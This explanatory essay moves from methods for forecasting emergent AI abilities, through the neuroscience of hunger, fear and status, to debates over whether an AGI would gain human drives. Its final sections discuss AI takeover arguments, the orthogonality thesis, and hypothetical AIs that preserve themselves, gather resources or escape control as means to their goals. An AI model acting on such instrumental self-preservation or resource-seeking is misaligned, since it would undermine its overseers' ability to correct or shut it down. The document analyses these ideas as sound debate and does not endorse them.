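A newer method gives the small models help instead of extra training. In work by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the models received part of a worked solution to each problem. The researchers showed them only the beginning, or hid words at random, and varied how much they revealed. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token of the answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. One formula could therefore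 describe both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)σ(β₁S + β₂H + β₃))

S is the logarithm of the model's computing power or number of parameters, and H is the amount of help. F is the flat level before the ability appears, B and A are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve, and the β's are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help.

On tests of school maths, competition maths and very difficult academic questions, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary method used the two smallest models in a family to forecast that a 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on the competition maths problems. The model actually scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

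The longest-range result came from the Delphi models and the version with a stronger helper. From models trained with no more than 10²⁰ operations, the researchers forecast the school maths score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the real score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations barely improved it.

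These forecasts also depended on training several models at most sizes. With one random seed per size for most of the series, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that identical training plans can produce models with different abilities.

Both methods have mainly been tested on abilities that did appear. Snell and colleagues chose four tests that larger models were already known to have learned, and the main comparison in *Hinted Scaling Laws* leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often either method would predict an ability that never appears. Hints also require a correct solution to each problem, which may not exist for tasks people cannot do.

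### Warning signs during training

Chance affects whether and when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models gained abilities earlier and in more of the training runs. Each ability appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the learned pattern into a version of the model from earlier in training, that version could already do the task.

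If an ability depends on a known internal component, researchers can watch for that component. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tracked when they learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. This ability requires a component that looks back at the previous token. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they formed the component. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run.

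The component was not a reliable sign by itself. Howe also blocked the ability in ten runs on an artificial language in which looking back one token was useful even without the ability. The component still formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. A rule based on more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The work is a single-author preprint on small models, and it offers no way to watch for an ability whose mechanism researchers don't already understand.

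### Putting a date on an ability

To turn a forecast about computing power into a date, forecasters have to estimate how fast developers will increase it. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). At that rate, Snell and colleagues' method, which works two to four times ahead in computing power, would give five months to a year of warning. A method that worked a thousand times ahead would give four or five years. Both estimates assume that developers keep the same training recipe, since a better one can produce an ability with less computing power.

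Forecasters often extend the trend in leading systems' results instead of extrapolating from small models. According to the same review, this method has worked reasonably well in related fields, such as in predicting the number of transistors on a chip, but it assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. People have also underestimated the pace of progress. Test designers expected many of their tests to remain difficult for years, but models reached nearly perfect scores on them within months.

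Changing the test can also change the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR has revised its set of tasks, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares METR's results for seven systems measured on both versions. When the task length doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every six months on the old version would therefore double about every five months on the new one, with the same systems. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from just over four months to almost six.

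Costa wanted to relate such results to the computing power used in training, but could not find enough data. Of the 62 systems Costa selected, only seven had both a METR task length and an estimate of their computing power. Estimates were missing for most closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the systems with openly available parameters had a METR result. The selection was not meant to be complete, but the gap in the data is large. METR's programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence. Developers can compare a new system with their own small models, but outsiders often lack the figures to do so.

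### Whether specific abilities are still a surprise

Ganguli and colleagues' claim still holds, but less strongly than in 2022. Forecasters can predict loss very accurately when the training recipe stays the same. They are also fairly good at predicting broad trends over a few years and averages over many tests, where variations in single tasks partly cancel out. They can sometimes forecast the score for a particular ability to within a few percentage points, even from models that score near zero. They are much worse at predicting when an ability will arrive, because that also depends on chance, changes in training and how quickly developers scale up.

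Ganguli and colleagues also described surprises that better curves would not prevent. People can give a language model any input they like, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. The developers of the game AI Dungeon, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. All the forecasts of abilities above began with a known task and a way to score it, and a forecaster without those has nothing to extrapolate.

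## Where human appetites, status-seeking and fear of scarcity come from

All the forecasts so far concern abilities, but appetite, status-seeking and the fear of scarcity are drives. The best evidence about their causes comes from people and other animals. Doctors and biologists can sometimes change a drive, or find someone who lacks it, and then check whether intelligence is affected.

We can test whether a trait is separate from intelligence by checking whether each can change while the other stays the same. If a person loses a trait but can think as well as before, intelligence is not enough to produce it. If an animal far less intelligent than a human has the same trait, the trait does not require human intelligence.

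If a disease removes a drive but leaves intelligence intact, intelligence alone is not enough to produce that drive. A disease that affects both does not show that one causes the other, because it may have damaged something they both need. A dead battery, for example, stops both a car's engine and its radio, even though the radio can play with the engine off.

The test is about what produces a trait in a living person or animal, so it cannot settle how the trait evolved or whether, for example, competition for rank helped make our ancestors more intelligent.

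### The hunger circuit

Fat tissue releases a hormone called leptin, and its level in the blood reflects how much fat the body has stored. In the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, POMC neurons reduce appetite and AgRP neurons increase it. Leptin activates the POMC neurons and quiets the AgRP neurons, as *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* explains. When someone fasts or loses a lot of fat, leptin falls, the POMC neurons become less active and the AgRP neurons more active, and the person gets hungry. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises during hunger, also activates the AgRP neurons.

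The AgRP neurons work mainly by silencing neurons that suppress eating. *The hypothalamus as the central regulator of energy balance* describes three ways they do this. The AgRP protein blocks the receptors through which those neurons receive the signal to suppress eating, and two other chemicals, neuropeptide Y and GABA, inhibit the neurons directly.

*AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that have eaten their fill start eating again when researchers activate their AgRP neurons, and that adult mice starve to death within days when researchers destroy those neurons. Activating the neurons also makes mice work for food. In an experiment described in *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons*, mice had learned a sequence of actions that earned them food when they were hungry. When researchers used light to activate the AgRP neurons, well-fed mice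 wanted food again and performed the sequence to get it.

AgRP neurons respond to more than the body's energy stores. The sight or smell of food quiets them before the animal has eaten, and signals from the gut then have to confirm that food has arrived. The neurons are less essential early in life. *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa* reports that destroying them in newborn mice has little effect, apparently because the developing brain can control feeding another way.

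### Children born without leptin

A few people inherit two faulty copies of the leptin gene and have no working leptin. *When Leptin Is Not There* counted only 67 cases in the medical literature. Affected children are born at a normal weight but soon become constantly hungry and severely obese.

Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues (2002), in *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*, treated three such children with daily leptin injections for up to four years. To measure appetite, they offered each child a meal after an overnight fast and secretly weighed what was left. The meal was originally 1,670 kilocalories, but the first child ate all of it, so they increased it to 4,400. After two months of treatment, the children ate 45% to 84% less than before.

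Sometimes a child's hunger came back, and two to four weeks later the child began to regain weight. In at least one case, this happened when the child's immune system was producing antibodies that neutralised the leptin. Each time, a higher dose reduced the child's appetite again. In the two children whose energy use the researchers could measure, it did not change significantly, so the treatment worked mainly through appetite.

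Leptin treatment also works in adults. Three leptin-deficient adults from a Turkish family ate 49% less after two weeks of treatment, according to *Hyperphagia in rare melanocortin-4 receptor pathway diseases*. *Phenotypic effects of leptin replacement on morbid obesity* reports that their average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) fell from 51.2 to 26.9 in 18 months. Weight-loss programmes and psychotherapy have not worked for people with this condition, according to *Management of Childhood Obesity*. Leptin does not help people whose leptin receptor is faulty, which is further evidence that it works through this circuit and not through encouragement or medical attention.

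In *My Genes Made Me Eat That*, a lecture to doctors in Belfast, Farooqi (2010) described how quickly the drive to eat can change. One two-year-old asked for food constantly and was delighted by plain crispbread. After a week of leptin, the children she treated refused food, and one mother burst into tears because she had never heard her children do so before.

Farooqi also asked patients to rate pictures. Before treatment, they gave every food ten out of ten, including cauliflower. After a week of leptin, before they had lost any weight, they gave cake five or six and cauliflower zero. Only their judgement of food had been unusual, since even before treatment they rated a Ferrari above a Mini. *Leptin Regulates Striatal Regions and Human Eating Behavior* (Farooqi, Bullmore and colleagues, 2007) reported a similar change in brain scans. Regions involved in reward responded strongly to food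 pictures before treatment and less strongly after a week of it.

### Whether intelligence stayed the same

The children's appetites changed strikingly, but the researchers did not test their intelligence before and after the first week. Farooqi describes two of her patients as developmentally normal, and a child's general intelligence seems unlikely to change much in seven days. But over longer periods, a lack of leptin may affect thinking as well as appetite.

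In *High morbidity and mortality in children with untreated congenital deficiency of leptin or its receptor*, Saeed, Khanam and colleagues (2023) studied 145 severely obese children in Pakistan. Of those who lacked leptin, 77% had difficulty learning and remembering new things, and only 22% of those over five went to school. Saeed and colleagues did not measure the children's cognitive abilities, and many of the children had other problems that could interfere with learning. They commonly had repeated infections, 74% had low oxygen levels, and other children often rejected them.

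The study also included 21 children with a different genetic fault, in the MC4R receptor, which the leptin circuit uses to suppress eating. Of these children, 61% were severely hungry, compared with 84% of those without leptin. Only 25% had learning difficulties, so at least some must have been severely hungry without any reported difficulty in learning. Of those over five, 75% went to school. But these children were less hungry on average than those without leptin, so the comparison does not completely separate the effects of hunger from those of leptin.

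One child, a Turkish boy who began leptin injections at age five, did take cognitive tests before and during treatment (Paz-Filho, Babikian and colleagues, 2008, *Leptin Replacement Improves Cognitive Development*). A percentile in the table is the share of children his age who would score lower than he did.

| Time of measurement | Food eaten per day (kcal) | Verbal score (percentile) | Nonverbal score (percentile) |
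|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 2,709 | 4th | 4th |
| Fourth week | 1,751 | Not tested | Not tested |
| About one year | 2,594 | 9th | 6th |
| About two years | 2,194 | 14th | 30th |

The boy's food intake fell by about a third in four weeks and had almost returned to its starting point after a year. His test scores followed a different pattern, rising slowly with the largest gain in the second year. If more intelligence caused more appetite, he should have become hungrier as his scores improved, but he ate less at the end than at the beginning.

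The case is weak evidence about the size of any effect on intelligence. It involves one boy, who took translated versions of American tests and started school between the second and third sessions. The testers offered him M&Ms to keep him interested in the first two sessions but did not need them in the third, so his motivation may also have changed. Leptin may support both appetite control and brain development without making one depend on the other.

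Mice have the same basic hunger circuit as people but far less intelligence, so hunger does not require human intelligence.

### A woman who shows little fear

Fear affects how people respond to many kinds of danger, including scarcity. The amygdala, a pair of structures in the brain, helps trigger fear. A woman known as S.M. has a rare disease that damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She scores in the normal range on standard tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception, although she has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces.

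*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten S.M., a woman with damage to both amygdalae. She had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders, so they took her to an exotic pet shop. She held a snake for more than three minutes, asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and tried to touch a tarantula before someone stopped her. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When asked why she wanted to touch animals she knew were dangerous, she said she was curious.

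They also took her to a haunted house at Halloween, where she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and poked one of them in the head. Frightening films had almost no effect on her either, although she said most people would find them scary. Other films made her laugh or shout in disgust. For three months, she rated her emotions several times a day when prompted by a handheld computer. She always gave the lowest rating to words such as "afraid" and "scared", but often reported other emotions.

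S.M. fits the first half of the test well because her intelligence is normal and her fear of outside threats is almost absent. Her knowledge of danger does little to protect her. People have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations probably contributed to this, although she also lives in a poor, high-crime area.

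But S.M. can feel fear. Feinstein (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, reported that breathing air with 35% carbon dioxide caused panic attacks in three patients with damage to both amygdalae. S.M. was one of them (Science News, *Nothing to fear but suffocation*). After one deep breath, the patients gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks (University of Iowa, *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats*, 2013). They said they had never felt anything like it.

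The first study had suggested that the brainstem could trigger fear of threats inside the body, such as a heart attack, without the amygdala. Fear therefore has more than one trigger, and S.M. has lost only one of them. This makes it clearer that fear is separate from intelligence, because her intelligence is the same whether she is unafraid of a snake or terrified after inhaling gas.

*Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that young monkeys with amygdalae damaged at two weeks old showed more fear than normal when they met other monkeys, and that another patient with amygdala damage expressed a normal range of emotion. So not everyone with such damage can be assumed to be like S.M. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that normal intelligence does not guarantee normal fear.

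### Dominance and prestige

In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people gain status in two ways. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* summarises their distinction between dominance and prestige. Dominance is influence gained through fear, for example by threatening violence or withholding resources. Prestige is influence that others freely give to someone with valuable skills or knowledge, because they want to stay close to that person and learn. An office might have one manager everyone obeys because he can ruin their careers, and another everyone asks for advice.

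Cheng, Tracy and Henrich later distinguished the two in experiments, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*. Both kinds of leader emerge even in groups of adults who have never met. Researchers have also found both in North America and in small-scale societies elsewhere, although *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, which reviews this evidence, notes that some researchers disagree.

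Dominance, one of the two routes to status, is common among social animals, including many that are much less intelligent than people, so it does not require human intelligence. *By Reverence, Not Fear* reports that there is almost no evidence of prestige, the other route, in other species. Henrich and Gil-White explain this by people's unusually heavy reliance on learning from one another. Someone who wants to learn to hunt has to work out who hunts well, and can save time by noticing whom others admire. In one experiment, even young children were twice as likely to copy an adult whom bystanders were watching as one whom bystanders ignored.

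Prestige therefore depends partly on intelligence, or at least on the ability to learn from others and judge their skill. This better explains why people admire experts than why experts enjoy being admired, since an expert could share her knowledge without caring who noticed.

High-status people get more deference and a larger share of resources, and others tend to assume they are competent, according to *Effects of dominance and prestige based social status on competition for attentional resources*. People might therefore seek status only as a way to get other things. To find out whether they also want it for its own sake, researchers would have to see whether they still pursue it when it brings no other benefit.

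Every culture has hierarchies, but that is not enough to show that everyone wants to be near the top. If two men in a village compete to be chief and everyone else would rather be left alone, the village still has a hierarchy.

Intelligence does not reliably bring status either. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of hierarchy in existing groups, but neither dominance nor prestige was related to how much members knew about a particular task. This fits poorly with the theory that prestige goes to the knowledgeable. The finding is only indirect evidence about the drive for status, because it concerns how much status people had, not how much they wanted, and knowledge of one task is not the same as general intelligence.

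The social setting affects which behaviour brings status. *Rebels with a cause?* reports that people tend to dislike those who dominate others and are reluctant to give them influence, but become less reluctant when the economy is uncertain or their group is competing with another. In parts of Melanesia, a "Big Man" attracts followers through skill and wealth, organises them to produce more, and shares the surplus, which attracts still more followers. Some of these leaders later exploit their followers. Similar people could therefore seek status by threatening, teaching or giving, depending on what those around them reward.

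The biology of status is much less clear than that of hunger. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns that almost no brain-imaging studies of people isolate prestige. Most examine how people respond to someone's position in a hierarchy, a position that could come from dominance, prestige or a score in a game. Such studies cannot identify a circuit for the wish to be admired comparable to the AgRP neurons that drive hunger.

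The argument for separating status-seeking from intelligence rests mainly on comparisons between species and between social settings. It is reasonably strong for dominance and weaker for prestige. It would be much stronger if there were a case, like leptin deficiency for appetite, in which the wish for status disappeared and returned while intelligence stayed the same.

### Scarcity in the body and the mind

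The body can respond to a shortage without any conscious fear of one. According to *Obesity and thinness*, the fall in leptin during starvation makes food more rewarding and drives a person to look for it. Low leptin also affects reproduction. When the children in Farooqi's studies relapsed and began to overeat, the night-time pulses of the hormones that control puberty flattened, and a higher dose of leptin restored them.

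Children without leptin behave as though food were scarce even when there is no shortage. More than half of such a child's weight may be fat, but without leptin the brain reacts as if the body's stores were empty. They do so because they lack a hormone, not because they have reasoned that food will run out.

According to scarcity theory, which *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* describes, a shortage of money makes people focus on the immediate problem and neglect other information, which can lead them to borrow too much. In this theory, the shortage also makes people think more about trade-offs, so they spend more consistently. It uses up mental capacity too, which makes them more averse to risk and more inclined to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

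The best-known evidence comes from experiments and field studies that Anandi Mani and colleagues published in 2013. The field studies compared the same Indian farmers before the harvest, when money was short, and after it. Mani and colleagues found that poverty impaired performance on tasks that required memory and logical thinking. They thought that money worries distracted people and left less working memory for other problems. Dang, Xiao and Dewitte (2015) report in their commentary on *Poverty impedes cognitive function* that the psychologist Kathleen Vohs proposed a different explanation, that financial strain uses up a limited capacity for self-control.

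Later results have been mixed. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* describes an experiment in two rural regions of China. Participants thought about either an urgent, difficult financial problem or an easier one, then took a short test of reasoning with patterns. In Yunnan, those given the difficult problem got 54.6% of the answers right, compared with 61.5% for those given the easier one. In Shaanxi, the scores were 60.2% and 58.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. Neither income nor the time since participants' last payment explained who was affected. Reviews of the wider research have also found inconsistent results, and *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor and the rich differently?* says that no comprehensive theory explains when such effects occur or whom they affect.

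If the effect is real, money worries lower test scores, which runs against the idea that intelligence creates the fear of scarcity. A farmer who worries more and scores lower before the harvest did not become worried because he became more intelligent. He may not have lost any underlying ability either, since his score can recover once he has been paid. If the effect is not real, money worries can rise and fall while reasoning stays the same, so the two would still be separate. The Shaanxi result might be an example of this, but only if thinking about the difficult problem made people there more worried.

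None of these experiments measures how much people fear scarcity when they have plenty. That fear probably depends heavily on experience and local customs. Someone who has lived through a famine may keep a full cupboard for life, while a Melanesian Big Man gains more by giving his surplus away than by storing it. Stored food rots, and followers who owe him something may protect him better in a bad year.

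### What intelligence adds

The evidence so far shows that intelligence is not enough to produce some of these drives, but it can still affect them. Hunger sends a mouse looking for food now, whereas a person who has just finished a large dinner can write a shopping list for next week, while her hunger neurons are quiet, because she knows she will be hungry again. Intelligence gives her more ways to satisfy the drive and more occasions to act on it. It also lets people worry about shortages they have never experienced, such as a failed harvest in another country or a pension that might run out in 30 years.

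An animal can compare its status only with that of the group members it meets, but people can compare their salaries, exam results and houses with those of millions of strangers, including dead ones. The richest person in a village can still feel poor after reading about a billionaire. These comparisons need language, numbers and institutions, and they can keep people seeking status long after they have enough food and safety.

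Intelligence may play a more basic role in the feeling of fear. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* argues that the amygdala controls defensive behaviour and bodily reactions without awareness, and that the conscious experience of fear comes from cognitive circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In some experiments, researchers showed people threatening images too briefly for them to notice. The images activated the amygdala and caused bodily reactions, but the participants did not report feeling afraid. On this view, an animal with simpler cognition might flee from danger without feeling what a person would call fear.

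Feinstein and colleagues argue instead that the bodily and behavioural response has to start before someone can experience fear, which would explain why S.M. reports so little of it although the relevant parts of her cortex are intact. The two accounts may be compatible, since feeling afraid could require both a defensive response and the ability to interpret it. Intelligence would then be necessary for fear as people experience it, but not sufficient.

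Intelligence seems to matter most in the fear of death, because only an animal that understands death can dread it years in advance. But S.M.'s questionnaire scores suggest that someone can know about death without being very afraid of it. She completed eight questionnaires about fear over three years, covering situations as different as public speaking and dying, and her scores were consistently near the bottom of the scale. This evidence comes from one person, and the scores combine many kinds of fear.

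## The argument that intelligence alone brings no human drives

S.M. has normal intelligence but handles snakes without fear, and a week of leptin can end a child's constant hunger. If a person can lack a drive and still be intelligent, a machine might too. Several scientists have similarly argued that an AGI would not want to survive or dominate anyone unless people gave it that desire.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Their argument has four steps:

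1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal.
2. Natural selection gave people and other animals their basic goals, such as staying alive, because those goals helped them survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

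Zador and LeCun conclude that an accidental takeover by AI is very unlikely. They argue that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. They think people expect a takeover because intelligence helped our primate ancestors, who were often violent, to win dominance, which makes intelligence and dominance seem linked. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that stories in which AI develops a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

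### Elephants, orangutans and women

Zador and LeCun suggest that we might see intelligence differently if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary. Females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

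Comparing the sexes within a species tests this well. Male and female elephants, for example, presumably differ little in intelligence but greatly in how much they fight for rank. The comparison is weaker evidence about testosterone, because the sexes also differ in many other ways. Zador and LeCun also claim that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no evidence.

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), reaches the same conclusion. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that people who fear AI domination confuse this ability with wanting something. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so in our brains reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker sees no reason why those goals would accompany reasoning in a machine.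 Elsewhere he cites women as an existing example of advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who quotes that line in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, adds that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and resist anyone who tries to change their goals. The same is true of both male and female elephants. These comparisons show that intelligence can exist without the urge to dominate, but not that it can exist without the urge to survive, since all these animals have that urge.

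Pinker also rejects the worry that an AI might cause a disaster by taking an instruction too literally, such as by flooding a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He argues that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But a con man can understand exactly what his victim wants and not care. Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something, so an AI that can work out what people want will not necessarily want the same thing.

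### The old brain and the new

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain to build intelligent machines, bases a similar argument on anatomy. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), as Kirkus Reviews describes it, he contrasts the neocortex, which only mammals have, with older parts of the brain that promote survival and reproduction. The neocortex does the thinking, and similar structures throughout it handle everything from vision to language. It allows people to spend their lives on poetry or mathematics despite the older parts' drives to fight rivals and find sexual partners. Hawkins therefore thinks engineers could copy the principles of the neocortex and leave out those drives.

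The hunger circuit fits Hawkins's division of the brain, because the hypothalamus is one of the older parts. Status-seeking fits less well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the book, asks how the desire to be popular could work if the two parts were so separate. On Hawkins's view, the desire comes from the old brain, but recognizing who is popular takes knowledge of the world that only the neocortex has. The two parts must therefore exchange a good deal of information, and nobody has fully explained how.

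Byrnes's main objection is that a machine that makes plans needs a source of motivation. A model of the world can predict what will happen if a robot turns left or right, but it cannot make one outcome preferable to the other. If engineers leave out the old brain, they have to supply motivation some other way, and Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem.

A reader who replied to *My "Thousand Brains" book review* on the forum of Hawkins's company, Numenta, thought that Byrnes made motivation too mysterious. The basal ganglia, brain structures involved in making decisions, learn from signals of reward and punishment, and the reader considered those signals the true source of motivation. That may be right about the brain, but engineers still have to choose the signals and find out what a machine learns from them.

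Hawkins's division gives a reason to think a machine could lack human drives, but a machine that acts will have motives of some kind.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. For example, an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculating the digits of pi forever.

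Bostrom contrasts an artificial mind with an intelligent alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, its young and, if it were a social animal, its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that could rewrite itself and had an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

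One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover truths, perhaps moral ones, that would change what it wanted. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But the thesis can still be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

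Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be very good at predicting and planning, for example by booking all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

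Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, challenge how people use the orthogonality thesis. A standard argument that AI threatens human existence combines the thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control. Müller and Cannon argue that the two claims rely on different meanings of intelligence. Escaping control would take general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching any given goal. If they are right, the two claims cannot be combined to support the argument's conclusion.

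Intelligence as defined above is instrumental, so Zador and LeCun's first premise is true almost by definition. But an AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, and these arguably include thinking critically about one's own goals. An AGI with the goal of counting sand might therefore question that goal.

An AGI may be able to question its goals, but it is much less clear that it would abandon them. People who reflect on their ambitions sometimes give them up and sometimes become more determined, depending on what else they care about. The ability to question a goal, which is a capability, does not imply a tendency to abandon it, which is a propensity. Müller and Cannon give a reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are completely independent in an AGI, but no reason to expect that reflection would make it hungry or greedy.

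The orthogonality thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises some writers for arguing that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as likely. People can make the same mistake in the other direction, by treating the possibility of an AGI without greed as evidence that AGI will not be greedy. A factory can paint a car any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey, and predicting that requires knowledge of manufacturers and buyers as well as paint.

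### What the premises leave out

If intelligence supplies only means, as Zador and LeCun hold, an AGI will not become greedy just because it has become more intelligent. Anyone who predicts a greedy AGI has to name some other cause.

But the premises do not show that an AGI will lack human drives. The argument is like concluding that a street must be dry because it has not rained, when a burst pipe could have soaked it. To rule out a survival instinct in AI, Zador and LeCun would need another premise, that only natural selection can produce one, and they do not argue for that.

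AI systems could acquire human-like drives from several sources other than intelligence. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that systems trained to imitate people will probably acquire people's objectives, such as staying alive and gaining power. Training by reward might strengthen these motives, and pursuing almost any goal might lead to similar behaviour. Boudry and Pinker both accept that their conclusion would change if AI systems had to compete with one another in a truly Darwinian way.

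The idea that intelligence will serve "whatever goals we set" also depends on developers being able to set a goal precisely. Human ambition spread without any plan, because it helped some of our ancestors to reproduce. Developers do have plans, but their training methods likewise strengthen whatever works, and the result may differ from what they intended. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal.

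### A drive and the work it does

Even an AGI with no human drives might behave as though it had them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI has no survival instinct or fear, but it avoids steering the robot in front of a truck because a smashed robot cannot fetch coffee.

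Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a drive from the behavior it produces. Fear of death keeps people alive while they pursue other things, whereas the robot preserves itself because of a prediction about coffee. An AI could also gather resources without being greedy, because matter and energy help with almost any goal. Similarly, a chess program can decisively beat an opponent without feeling competitive. They argue that the danger comes from the behavior, whatever the reason for it.

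*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the argument's most detailed example, which is curiosity. A curious person has an impulse to investigate, enjoys finding the answer, and usually thinks well of curiosity itself. Her curiosity is useful because she learns things that help her later. A machine could get the same benefit by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it could expect to do if it knew something before it acted.

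Suppose the coffee robot can take a short route over a bridge or a long route around it. The short route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed, and the long route always takes 20. The bridge is open 70% of the time.

| What the robot does | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Always takes the long route | 20 |
| Always tries the bridge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 |
| Finds out first, then chooses | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 |

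Without checking, the robot's best option takes 19 minutes, so the information is worth 6 minutes. If checking takes less than that, the robot should check, and it doesn't need to find bridges interesting to do so.

The value of an unexpected discovery is harder to calculate. A person might dig up a discoloured patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about what is worth investigating come from past cases where investigating proved useful, and that a machine could learn from such cases too. It might adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, but digging up discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

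The same argument applies to boredom. Boredom stops people from repeating one thing forever when something better may be available. A machine could instead calculate how long to keep trying new options before settling on the best one it had found. If it wanted only tasty cheesecake, it might try every plausible recipe and then eat the best one forever. It would know that a person would find this boring, but would have no reason to mind.

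Such a machine would also not give itself human feelings just because they are pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it made itself happy, it would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes. It judges the change by what it wants now, so it does not make it. A person offered a pill that would make her care only about titanium cubes would refuse for the same reason.

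Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely do such work by calculation, because that is the most efficient way, but they do not claim certainty. They allow that a language model might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. The difference matters for predicting its behaviour. If staying in operation stopped being useful for fetching coffee, a robot that only calculated would stop protecting itself, whereas one with something like a survival instinct might continue. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for goals that are only useful as means, pointing out that most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

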